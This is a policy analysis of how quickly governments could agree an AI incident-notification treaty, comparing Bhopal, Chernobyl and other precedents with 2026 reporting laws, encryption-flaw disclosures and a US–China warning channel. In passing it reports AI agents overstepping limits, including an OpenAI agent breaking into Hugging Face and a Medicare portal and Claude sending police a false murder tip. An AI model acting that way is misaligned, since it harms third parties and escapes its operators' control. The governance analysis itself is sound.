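The worst industrial accident in history happened at a foreign-controlled plant. On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide factory in the Indian city of Bhopal leaked about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas. Indian authorities eventually recognised more than 5,000 deaths, and some estimates are several times higher. The American company Union Carbide owned 50.9% of the Indian company that ran the factory, and institutions controlled by the Indian government owned about 22%.

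In 1985 India passed a law that made its government the only representative of the Bhopal victims, and sued Union Carbide in New York. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker. The American judge sent the case to India in 1986, and the company settled in 1989 for $470 million, after India had asked for about $3 billion. The US government was not a defendant. In October 1986 Congress passed a law requiring American factories to tell local communities about dangerous chemicals, but governments did not adopt a treaty on preventing major industrial accidents, through the International Labour Organization, until 1993. Bhopal killed far more people at once than Chernobyl did, but the treaty missed the twelve-month limit by more than seven years.

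The gas stayed in India, which probably explains the lack of a notification treaty. No neighbouring state had suffered, so none demanded a warning system, and the rule from the Trail case did not apply. This doesn't fully explain the slow progress on safety rules, because many countries had similar factories and could see that the same might happen to them.

Another accident helps to separate the effect of private ownership from that of the border. On 1 November 1986 a fire broke out at a warehouse near Basel owned by the Swiss chemical company Sandoz. Water from the fire hoses washed pesticides into the Rhine and killed fish far downstream in Germany, and the Swiss were slow to warn their neighbours. The nuclear notification treaty had entered into force five days earlier and offered a model to copy, but it did not apply to chemicals. The countries along the Rhine agreed on a voluntary clean-up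 programme within a year, but European governments did not adopt a treaty on industrial accidents that cross borders until March 1992. The fire killed no people, which must have reduced the pressure for a treaty, but it is hard to blame the delay on a lack of cross-border harm.

Private ownership doesn't rule out a treaty, though. In March 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and polluted the coasts of Britain and France. Its international ties were about as complicated as those in the Indonesian water example: it sailed under the Liberian flag with an Italian crew, on charter to an American company, and carried oil for BP. In November 1969, 32 months later, governments adopted a treaty that directed claims for oil pollution to the ship's registered owner, who had to carry insurance. They did not have to decide which country was morally to blame. This is a hopeful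 precedent for a liability treaty on AI, but not for one within twelve months.

### How a warning would travel

Before a government can warn other states about a private company's AI system, it has to hear about the problem from the company or from someone the system has harmed. In the Hugging Face case, according to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites, OpenAI didn't realise it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach, and by then the victim had already contacted the FBI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

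Several governments now require companies to report serious incidents. The rules differ on which incidents companies must report and how quickly.

| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline after it finds out | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
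| EU code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act | The same, with deadlines by type of harm | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The same |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an emergency authority if the danger is imminent |
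| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly similar incidents | 72 hours | A new state office |
| China's cybersecurity rules of 2025 | Larger network incidents, whether or not AI is involved | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | The police and cyberspace regulators |
| China's generative AI rules of 2023 | Illegal content that a provider discovers | No fixed number of hours | The relevant regulators |

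The Chinese deadlines are by far the shortest, but they apply to disruption of networks and data, and a model could do serious harm without disrupting either. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

All these deadlines start when the company discovers the incident, so none of them fixes late discovery. OpenAI learned of the Medicare break-in in mid-August. Under a five-day deadline, it would have reported the break-in around 20 August instead of 10 September, which would have been a real improvement but still about nine weeks after the breach.

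The triggers can also be too narrow. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody was. California's governor had earlier vetoed a broader bill, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, now calls the veto a mistake. After the attack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. This repeats the 1986 argument over when a state must notify others. Requiring actual injury limits trivial reports, but it also excludes near misses, and reports of those would give other countries time to prepare.

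None of these laws requires the authority that receives a report to warn governments outside its jurisdiction. California's emergency office may pass a report on to the federal government, which would decide whether to tell anyone abroad. A warning about a model made in San Francisco might therefore have to go from the company to the state government, then to the federal government, then to a foreign ministry and finally to the agency that needs it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in applying its law will affect AI governance around the world, and this is one way they could.

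Under the European rules, an American company that offers its most capable models in the EU has to report serious incidents directly to the AI Office, without waiting for the US government. The EU can demand this because companies want access to its market. Indonesia could pass a similar law, but a developer might find it easier to withdraw from its smaller market than to comply.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

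In the most revealing recent case, Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when they discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption methods that keep internet traffic secure. In a joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say they "promptly reported" the flaws to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't judge how prompt the reports were.

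VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the conversations began in the summer. They involved the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models. Google took part to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether they all did.

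On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies named neither the companies nor the algorithms. A day later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he said those were questions "for NSA".

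Here, two companies told their home government, the United States, about the problem, and it told Britain, though no treaty required any of this. A notification treaty could still be useful, because Britain is one of the United States' closest intelligence partners, and countries without such a relationship got only a public statement that left out the most useful facts. Britain also couldn't have discovered the problem itself, as Sweden did in 1986 when it detected radiation from Chernobyl, because a weakness in mathematics gives off nothing that instruments can detect.

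The American government had a reason for secrecy that the Soviet government lacked in 1986. A detailed account of an encryption flaw could help an enemy exploit it, whereas a radiation reading does not help anyone build a reactor. According to VandeHei, American intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work. An AI notification treaty would have to let governments send a warning while withholding the method, much as the American agencies did in public. How well the treaty worked would then depend heavily on how much each government chose to withhold.

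Chinese rules could block a warning even earlier. Since 2021, China has required companies to report security flaws in network products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. The same rules forbid anyone from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. A flaw in the mathematics of encryption may not fall under these rules, but a Chinese company that found one would have little reason to risk breaking them by warning anyone in London.

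The episode also affects the question of due diligence. The official American programme for testing models before release is voluntary (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Yet the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, according to *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), which is based on VandeHei's report. If a model that the government let through later caused a disaster abroad, the victims could argue that Washington had known what the model could do and had been able to stop its release. The company's conduct would still not count as the state's own, because letting a company proceed is not the same as directing it. But it would be much harder for Washington to argue that it could not have known about the danger.

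### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models weaken almost every link between the company and its home state. The owner of the Trail smelter could reduce its emissions when the tribunal told it to, but a company that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies. The company may not know an accident has happened, because the people running the copies have no obligation to tell it, and a reporting deadline can't start running until it finds out.

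Responsibility is also harder to assign when another company has changed the model. Tran imagines a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American company such as Meta. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the firm's own government can pursue the firm, but the American company's share of the responsibility is legally unsettled. The firm may have removed the American company's safeguards. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Someone could make a model far more dangerous with much less computing power than that.

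Due diligence would then have to focus on the decision to publish the model, because the home state has no control after that. A government could require tests before release and forbid the release of models that fail them. If it required nothing, a victim state would have a reasonable complaint, at least where the danger was foreseeable. That complaint would weaken with each year and each modification between the release and the disaster.

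### Two countries and a few companies

The origins of AI are less diffuse than all this may suggest. Wilkinson and colleagues put the United States and China far ahead of every other country in AI development, and note that private companies hold most of the relevant data on AI failures. The three companies that VandeHei names in the conversations about cryptography are all American. If a frontier model causes a disaster while running on its developer's servers, people will probably know within days which company made it, and that company will almost certainly be based in one of those two countries.

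Given this concentration, a treaty could treat the country where a frontier developer has its headquarters as the originating state for sending warnings, wherever the servers and customers are. The oil pollution treaty made a similar choice when it picked the registered shipowner, who was easy to identify but not always the person most at fault. In the Indonesian example, the United States would have to send the warning, and legal disputes over Ireland's and Singapore's roles could wait. Tran's worry about small firms that can't pay matters less here, because a warning costs very little and the duty would fall on a government.

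The rule would work less well for old or modified open-weight models, and hardly at all if investigators could not tell which model an attacker had used. For hosted frontier models, though, identifying the originating state seems a smaller obstacle to a quick notification treaty than the number of countries in a supply chain suggests. Because frontier AI is concentrated in the United States and China, the duty would fall mainly on them, and the treaty would achieve little unless both accepted it.

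## Checking whether a forum and a draft text are ready

If the United States and China decided tomorrow that they wanted a notification treaty for AI, they would still need somewhere to negotiate, experts to advise them and a text to start from. In 1986 the IAEA supplied all three. Its board could convene members from both Cold War blocs, its staff included nuclear specialists and treaty lawyers, and its guidelines of 1984 and 1985 served as the starting text.

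### Where governments could negotiate

No single body offers the same combination for AI, although several have part of it.

| Forum | Members | Powers | Staff | Status | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Publishes an annual assessment | Support from UN officials | Members appointed in February 2026 | Experts from both, but the US voted against the appointments |
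| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | Discussion only | Support from UN officials | Annual, with the first meeting set for July 2026 | Both may attend |
| Network of national AI safety and security institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch in 2024 | Joint research and testing | Technical staff of each institute | Active, but dropped "safety" from its name in 2025 | US only |
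| OECD | Mostly rich democracies | Recommendations, definitions and incident data | Permanent policy and legal staff | Active | US only |
| Council of Europe's AI convention | European and other states that join | Binding duties on human rights and democracy | The Council's own officials | Adopted in May 2024, not in force by the start of 2026 | The US signed in 2024, China did not |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | Promotes cooperation | Headquarters in Shanghai | Founding agreement signed in July 2026 | China, but not the US among the founders named in the press |
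| Manchester Compact | Proposed to the G20 | Principles and standards | Britain's AI Security Institute | Announced in November 2026 | Both belong to the G20, but Britain has named no signatories |

Of these, only the UN and the G20 have both the United States and China as full members. The UN's two AI initiatives, the panel and the Dialogue, can't negotiate a treaty. The panel assesses evidence on civilian AI and isn't allowed to tell governments what to do, and the Dialogue meets once a year. But the General Assembly can set up a negotiating committee whenever a majority of states wants one, as it did for cybercrime in 2019, and the UN has experienced treaty lawyers.

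The UN has no staff of engineers who can examine a frontier model, and governments have been reluctant to pay for one. Chesterman (2026), who was the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that governments at the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future showed little interest in ambitious new AI institutions and even less in funding them.

The national institutes have the opposite strengths. The British and American institutes have tested frontier models together, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). They could probably tell a negotiator what had gone wrong with a model. But China is not in their network, and the institutes depend on the governments that fund them. Britain and the United States had both dropped the word "safety" from their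 institutes' names within two years of the first AI safety summit in 2023.

The other bodies mostly divide along geopolitical lines. The OECD and the Council of Europe have staff who could help write a treaty, but China belongs to neither. China is setting up its own organisation, and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. If an American model caused a disaster, China might propose talks in Shanghai while the United States turned to its allies, and they could lose weeks arguing about where to meet, which nobody did in 1986.

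Still, the Shanghai agreement and the Council of Europe's convention show that some governments will sign a binding text on AI without a disaster. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the Shanghai organisation in July 2025, and states signed the founding agreement less than a year later. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the founding agreement a treaty. The two agreements don't show that the United States and China would accept the same binding duty without a disaster.

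### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to bring both powers into one agreement. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Burnham presented it as an honest broker in September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

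- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public know about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands.

Before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could partly make up for the G20's lack of a permanent staff.

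Burnham has not said that the compact would be binding. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law. It would therefore be asking other governments to accept principles that it has not yet put into a dedicated law. Krasodomski (2026) writes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the United States and China on board. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), the Greek news site Enikos's summary of a Politico report, mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable.

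A voluntary compact would fail the twelve-month test, but it could make a later treaty much easier to write. The nuclear guidelines of 1985 were also voluntary, and governments turned them into a treaty a year later. The second guardrail could develop the same way, although it would first have to require governments, as well as developers, to report. American and Chinese officials would also need to help write the standards, as Soviet and American experts helped write the guidelines.

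A new AI agency created in response to a first disaster would probably come too late to help with the treaty that followed. Chesterman argues that major changes to global institutions require a crisis, and gives the United Nations and the IAEA as examples. But the IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after the bombing of Hiroshima. The United States and China could negotiate directly, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did over the 1963 test ban, but then they would have to supply their own experts and draft.

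### Four proposed agreements

Several researchers have proposed AI agreements in advance of a disaster. Two of the proposals would cap the computing power used to train a model at 10^24 floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models, only above 10^25 operations. The cap would therefore ban the training of some models that European law considers too small for those rules.

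*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a complete treaty text in fourteen articles. It would require states to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI above the cap, for both civilian and military purposes. The ban on possession would cause immediate trouble, because governments would have to outlaw model files that people around the world have already downloaded. By one estimate, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24.

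Miotti's treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it, so two countries with no AI industry could bring it into force without changing anything. Miotti left the creation of an inspecting agency to later negotiations, but a cap would not reassure the United States or China unless each could check that the other was obeying it.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a plan centred on checking compliance. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their plan would ban new training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24, but people could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing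 power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

The plan would also restrict research, because better training methods can substitute for computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 operations in late 2026 would be as capable as one trained with 27 times as many in late 2023, when Miotti published the draft. Newer estimates of the rate are higher. If a draft treaty with a fixed cap went unused, the cap would allow more dangerous models every year, so both proposals provide for changing it.

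Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The agreement would put the United States and China in charge of an executive council, partly so that two governments could amend the rules quickly. The halt itself, however, might last for decades. They also describe a staged version that would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures. This first stage is much closer than the full agreement to what governments accepted in 1986.

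Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty. Developers could train large models if they passed audits, but governments would have to pause any model that the safety institutes judged unacceptably risky. This is mainly a safety-standards treaty, with a development limit for models that fail. The proposal lists provisions but has no drafted articles, and it leaves the institutes to set the computing threshold. Earlier proposals put such thresholds anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, so negotiating the threshold alone could take months.

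The audits are also a problem because, as Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge, nobody yet knows how to design tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. They quote the British institute's view that its tests can't certify a system as safe. For security reasons, each institute might be able to test only its own country's models thoroughly. The Chinese government would then have to accept an American institute's verdict on an American model. The proposal doesn't specify what would happen if two institutes disagreed.

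In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas consider a framework convention, which sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. States can join before they have settled the hardest questions, but the general duties may achieve little and the protocols may never come. Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend including specific obligations from the start on matters where states already agree.

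The ozone treaties show how this can work. States adopted a framework convention in March 1985, two months before scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole. The convention required little beyond research and cooperation, but when alarm grew, negotiators already had a treaty they could attach the Montreal Protocol to in 1987. The climate convention of 1992 is less encouraging, since governments are still arguing about how to carry out its aims.

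| Proposal | Main obligation | State of the text | Outcome it serves | Chance of adoption within a year of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Ban AI above 10^24 operations | Complete articles | Development-limits treaty | Very low, because it would outlaw models already in use |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audit large models and pause unsafe ones | List of provisions | Mainly a safety-standards treaty | Low, because the tests and threshold are unsettled |
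| Scher and colleagues | Halt larger training runs, monitor chips and restrict research | Complete draft with commentary | Development-limits treaty | Very low for the full agreement, higher for its first stage |
| Villalobos and Maas | General duties, with protocols later | Study of a possible design | Any of the three, depending on the duties included | Moderate if the first specific duty is notification |

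A complete draft evidently isn't the main advantage, since the two most fully drafted proposals are also the most demanding. Researchers wrote all four proposals and, unlike the people who drafted the nuclear guidelines, didn't have to find wording that rival governments could tolerate.

### What a notification treaty would have to say

None of the four is a notification treaty, although Article VIII of Miotti's draft contains parts of one. It would create a hotline between leaders and oblige states to report dangerous AI development, dangerous capabilities and other threats to global security. It would also require developers to pass on what they know. But it sets no deadline and doesn't say who should receive a state's report.

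A separate treaty could be short. Adapting the 1986 text to private companies and software would take at least these clauses:

- The state where the developer has its headquarters must warn the states at risk. Any other member with important information must share it too.
- Each state must make its companies report serious incidents to it.
- A first warning must go out within a fixed time, such as 24 hours after the government learns of the incident, even if the cause is uncertain. Updates follow.
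- The warning must identify the system, what happened, who may be affected and how they can protect themselves. A state may withhold details that would help an attacker.
- Every state must keep a contact point open day and night, and one existing body must forward the warnings.

The second clause is the main addition to the 1986 treaty and the hardest for governments to carry out, since some would need new laws. It might also limit the treaty to states that can pass those laws quickly. As a compromise, the duty to warn could apply at once, and governments could have a year or two to introduce company reporting.

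Negotiators would also have to decide how many states, or which ones, must ratify the treaty before it enters into force. If any three states were enough, as in 1986, it could begin without the United States or China. If both had to ratify it first, either could block it indefinitely. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States and China, and has still not entered into force. Letting the AI treaty start with a few members and putting diplomatic pressure on the others to join would be safer.

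### Which incidents a state should report

The hardest clause is the definition of a reportable incident. Negotiators could use the definitions the OECD published in 2024. An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to certain harms, including injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights. A *serious AI incident* involves a graver form of the same harms, such as a death. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

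If the treaty covered every AI incident, governments would have to warn one another about copyright infringements. Limiting it to serious incidents could exclude some major disruptions, because the OECD's definition covers disruption of infrastructure only if it is both serious and irreversible. If an AI agent blacked out half a country and engineers restored the power the next morning, a government could argue that the disruption was reversible and that it had no duty to report it unless the blackout had killed someone or seriously harmed people or property.

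Limiting the treaty to serious incidents would also exclude most near misses, including the encryption flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI found. Adding hazards would cover them, but the word "plausibly" leaves much to the judgment of the government that has to make the embarrassing report. The drafters of the 1986 convention had the same problem with "radiological safety significance".

Health law offers a better model. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, a government assesses an outbreak by asking whether it is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. For AI, the questions could be:

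1. Has the event caused serious harm, or could it soon do so?
2. Did the system behave in a way its developer did not expect?
3. Do other countries use the same system, or have the same weakness?
4. Would other governments have good reason to restrict the system if they knew?

Requiring any two yeses would cover too many incidents. Claude's false murder tip in Philadelphia would have qualified because it was unexpected and people in many countries use the same model. The United States would then have had to alert all those countries to a message in a spam folder. The test should therefore require a yes to the first question and to at least one other.

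| Event | OECD "serious incident" | OECD "hazard" | Revised four-question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | No | Doubtful | No |
| OpenAI agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal | Probably not | Yes | Probably, because the portal held private information |
| Encryption flaws found in tests of unreleased models | No | Yes | Yes |
| One-day blackout caused by an AI agent | Arguable | Yes | Yes |

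The test still relies on the government's honesty. The health regulations partly address this by letting the World Health Organization ask a government to confirm unofficial reports, with a first reply due within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019 the organisation noticed a statement about pneumonia cases on a Wuhan website. It asked China for information the next day and received some on 3 January. The reply was late, but asking was still faster than waiting for a government to volunteer the news. An AI treaty could let the body that forwards the warnings follow up on reports from companies, victims or research groups such as Transluce.

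Governments might not realise that AI is involved, either. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* (*Time*, December 2025), Truby imagines failing card payments, ambulances sent to the wrong address and emergency broadcasts that nobody trusts. Truby argues that the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure, and that AI's role might emerge only later, if at all. A treaty should therefore apply as soon as a government has reasonable grounds to suspect that an AI system contributed, because one that covered only confirmed AI incidents would be useless in those first hours.

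### What governments could prepare now

Truby wants governments to have emergency response plans for AI. Naked Capitalism's *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025) objects that the article treats panic as the real danger, when the underlying breakdowns may be difficult or impossible to repair. Reliable public information helps against panic, but repairing a broken payment system takes engineers and spare capacity, which a notification treaty would not provide.

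The Chatham House paper's recommendations deal more directly with what follows a disaster. Its main proposal is for governments to agree on "off-the-shelf" treaties, including the principal duties and how to enforce them, without yet committing to join. The example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added refrigerant gases called HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. An American-led draft had been ready for years before governments were willing to adopt one. Having the draft saved time at that point, but there is little sign that it made governments more willing.

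Governments could also agree on red lines, which are AI risks they all consider unacceptable. Crossing one would set off a procedure arranged in advance. For example, if someone tried to design a biological weapon using AI, governments would share information about the attempt. Officials wouldn't have to debate during an event whether it was grave enough to act on. But the red lines would need definitions as careful as those in a treaty, and rival governments may be slow to agree on any that affect their own military programmes.

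Other measures do not require a treaty. Chatham House wants the safety institutes to have a formal role in a crisis. It also wants governments to have emergency powers, subject to court review, to demand data from companies or temporarily restrict a system. The Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. Chatham House also recommends confidential channels between officials and between technical experts, so that governments can compare facts before accusing one another in public.

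The paper suggests that teams from allied countries investigate a disaster, because those countries already share intelligence. Such teams could start quickly, but their findings might not convince a country outside the alliance, just as China did not endorse the allied accusation over WannaCry. For a treaty that includes China, at least a few Chinese experts would have to see the evidence themselves.

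### Whether a prepared text would fit the disaster

A prepared text could fit the disaster badly. Suppose governments spend two years on an agreement for power failures caused by AI, and then someone uses an open-weight model to help engineer a pathogen. Rules on grid operators would be irrelevant. The plan by Scher and colleagues would also fit poorly, because it lets people keep using existing models, and the pathogen's designer would not have trained a new one.

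Chatham House proposes writing the treaty in modules and choosing those that suit the crisis. One module might cover warnings, another joint investigations and another the suspension of a dangerous service. This is sensible, but governments would still have to agree on which modules to adopt during the crisis, which is a bad time to negotiate. The United States and China would probably choose the least demanding ones. That may make a quick treaty easier, because they could adopt the warning module without settling the rest.

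The objection is also weaker for notification than for other duties. A limit on training has to specify a technology, and a safety standard has to specify what developers should do, so both can become outdated or miss the cause of the next disaster. A duty to warn can apply whatever the cause, if the drafters define its scope broadly. The two nuclear treaties of 1986 differed in scope. The assistance treaty covered any radiological emergency, so Panama could use it for a hospital accident, but the notification treaty covered only radioactive releases that might cross a border.

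## Checking whether the United States and China would accept an obligation

The United States and China have already agreed, without a disaster to prompt them, to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They announced it on 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, along with regular official talks on AI. The arrangement is not a treaty, but it is the best evidence of how much the two governments will accept before a disaster.

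### The channel and the dialogue

The two leaders had agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start official talks on AI. Their governments had held only one earlier round, in Geneva in May 2024. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without another round.

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The proposal left out American export controls on chips, the subject the two sides were least likely to agree on. Five days later, the leaders of both countries had accepted it in principle.

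The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council announced "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name. The Chinese statement kept the old one. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a government could argue that a treaty duty to report "SI incidents" did not cover an ordinary AI agent.

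Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also warned that "our interests will not always coincide". The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

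### What the November meeting settled

Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

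The Chinese foreign ministry's account is vaguer. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the account has Xi calling for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and Trump calling for cooperation, but describes no specific safety mechanism. It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of talks planned for November. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

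The military understanding extends an older one. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called this a big victory for Biden, but the American government had already adopted that policy, so it had to change almost nothing. The 2026 version covers more operations, although nobody has defined "major" or said how either country could check on the other. Both understandings restrict how armed forces use AI but leave companies free to develop it.

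### The channel and the 1986 treaty

| | Notification treaty of 1986 | US–China channel of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binds the states that join | Political commitment, with no published legal duty |
| Trigger | A radioactive release that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" | "Serious" incidents, in Bessent's description, with no public definition |
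| Content | The plant, time, cause, release, weather and protective measures | Not public |
| Deadline | "Forthwith", with updates | Prompt warning expected, but no public time limit |
| Membership | Open to any state | The United States and China |

Suppose an American company discovers that its agent has spent a month inside the computers of a Chinese port. A treaty like the 1986 one would oblige the US government to tell China at once. If the two countries had only the channel, American officials could spend weeks deciding whether a warning was in their interest, and they would break no rule by staying silent. The two governments also don't seem to have settled who would receive a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after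 an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without a shared understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Some supporters of a U.S.-China channel for AI incidents want it to stay voluntary. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published in the newsletter logogram, recommends a narrow exchange of technical information with no enforceable commitments, and routine use to keep the channel working. The channel would cover misuse by criminals, malfunctions, loss of control and stolen models, while attacks attributed to a government would be handled separately. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want regular meetings modelled on the two countries' talks about military safety at sea.

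The maritime talks are a mixed precedent. They began in 1998 and have outlasted several crises, but China cancelled a round in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A legal duty to take the call would have made his refusal a breach of an agreement, which is at least somewhat harder to defend, though it could not have forced him to answer.

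The channel could help or hinder a later treaty. If officials use it for small incidents, they will learn what a useful warning contains, and a disaster could prompt them to turn a working practice into law, as drafters did in 1986 with the nuclear guidelines. But a working channel would weaken the case for a treaty, because governments could point to it after an AI disaster, as they could point to existing notification rules after Fukushima. The pressure for a binding duty would probably be greatest if the channel existed and one government failed to use it.

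### What each outcome would cost

A duty to warn is the least burdensome of the three kinds of treaty, but a report about a malfunctioning model may reveal what the model can do or where it is weak. The encryption flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI found would have been awkward to report to China in any detail. However, a warning can leave out the method, and the other side provides information in return. Former American officials told Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026) that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn similar things about American models.

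China also has a defensive reason to want early warnings, even from a rival, because an American model might cause trouble in China. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told ThePrint that the Chinese side was concerned about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

Safety standards would be harder to accept because someone has to judge whether companies meet them. Exchanging advice on testing, as Bessent proposes, is fairly harmless. But proving that a particular model passed a test may mean showing foreigners its safeguards, its failures and perhaps how the company trained it, all of which a competitor could use.

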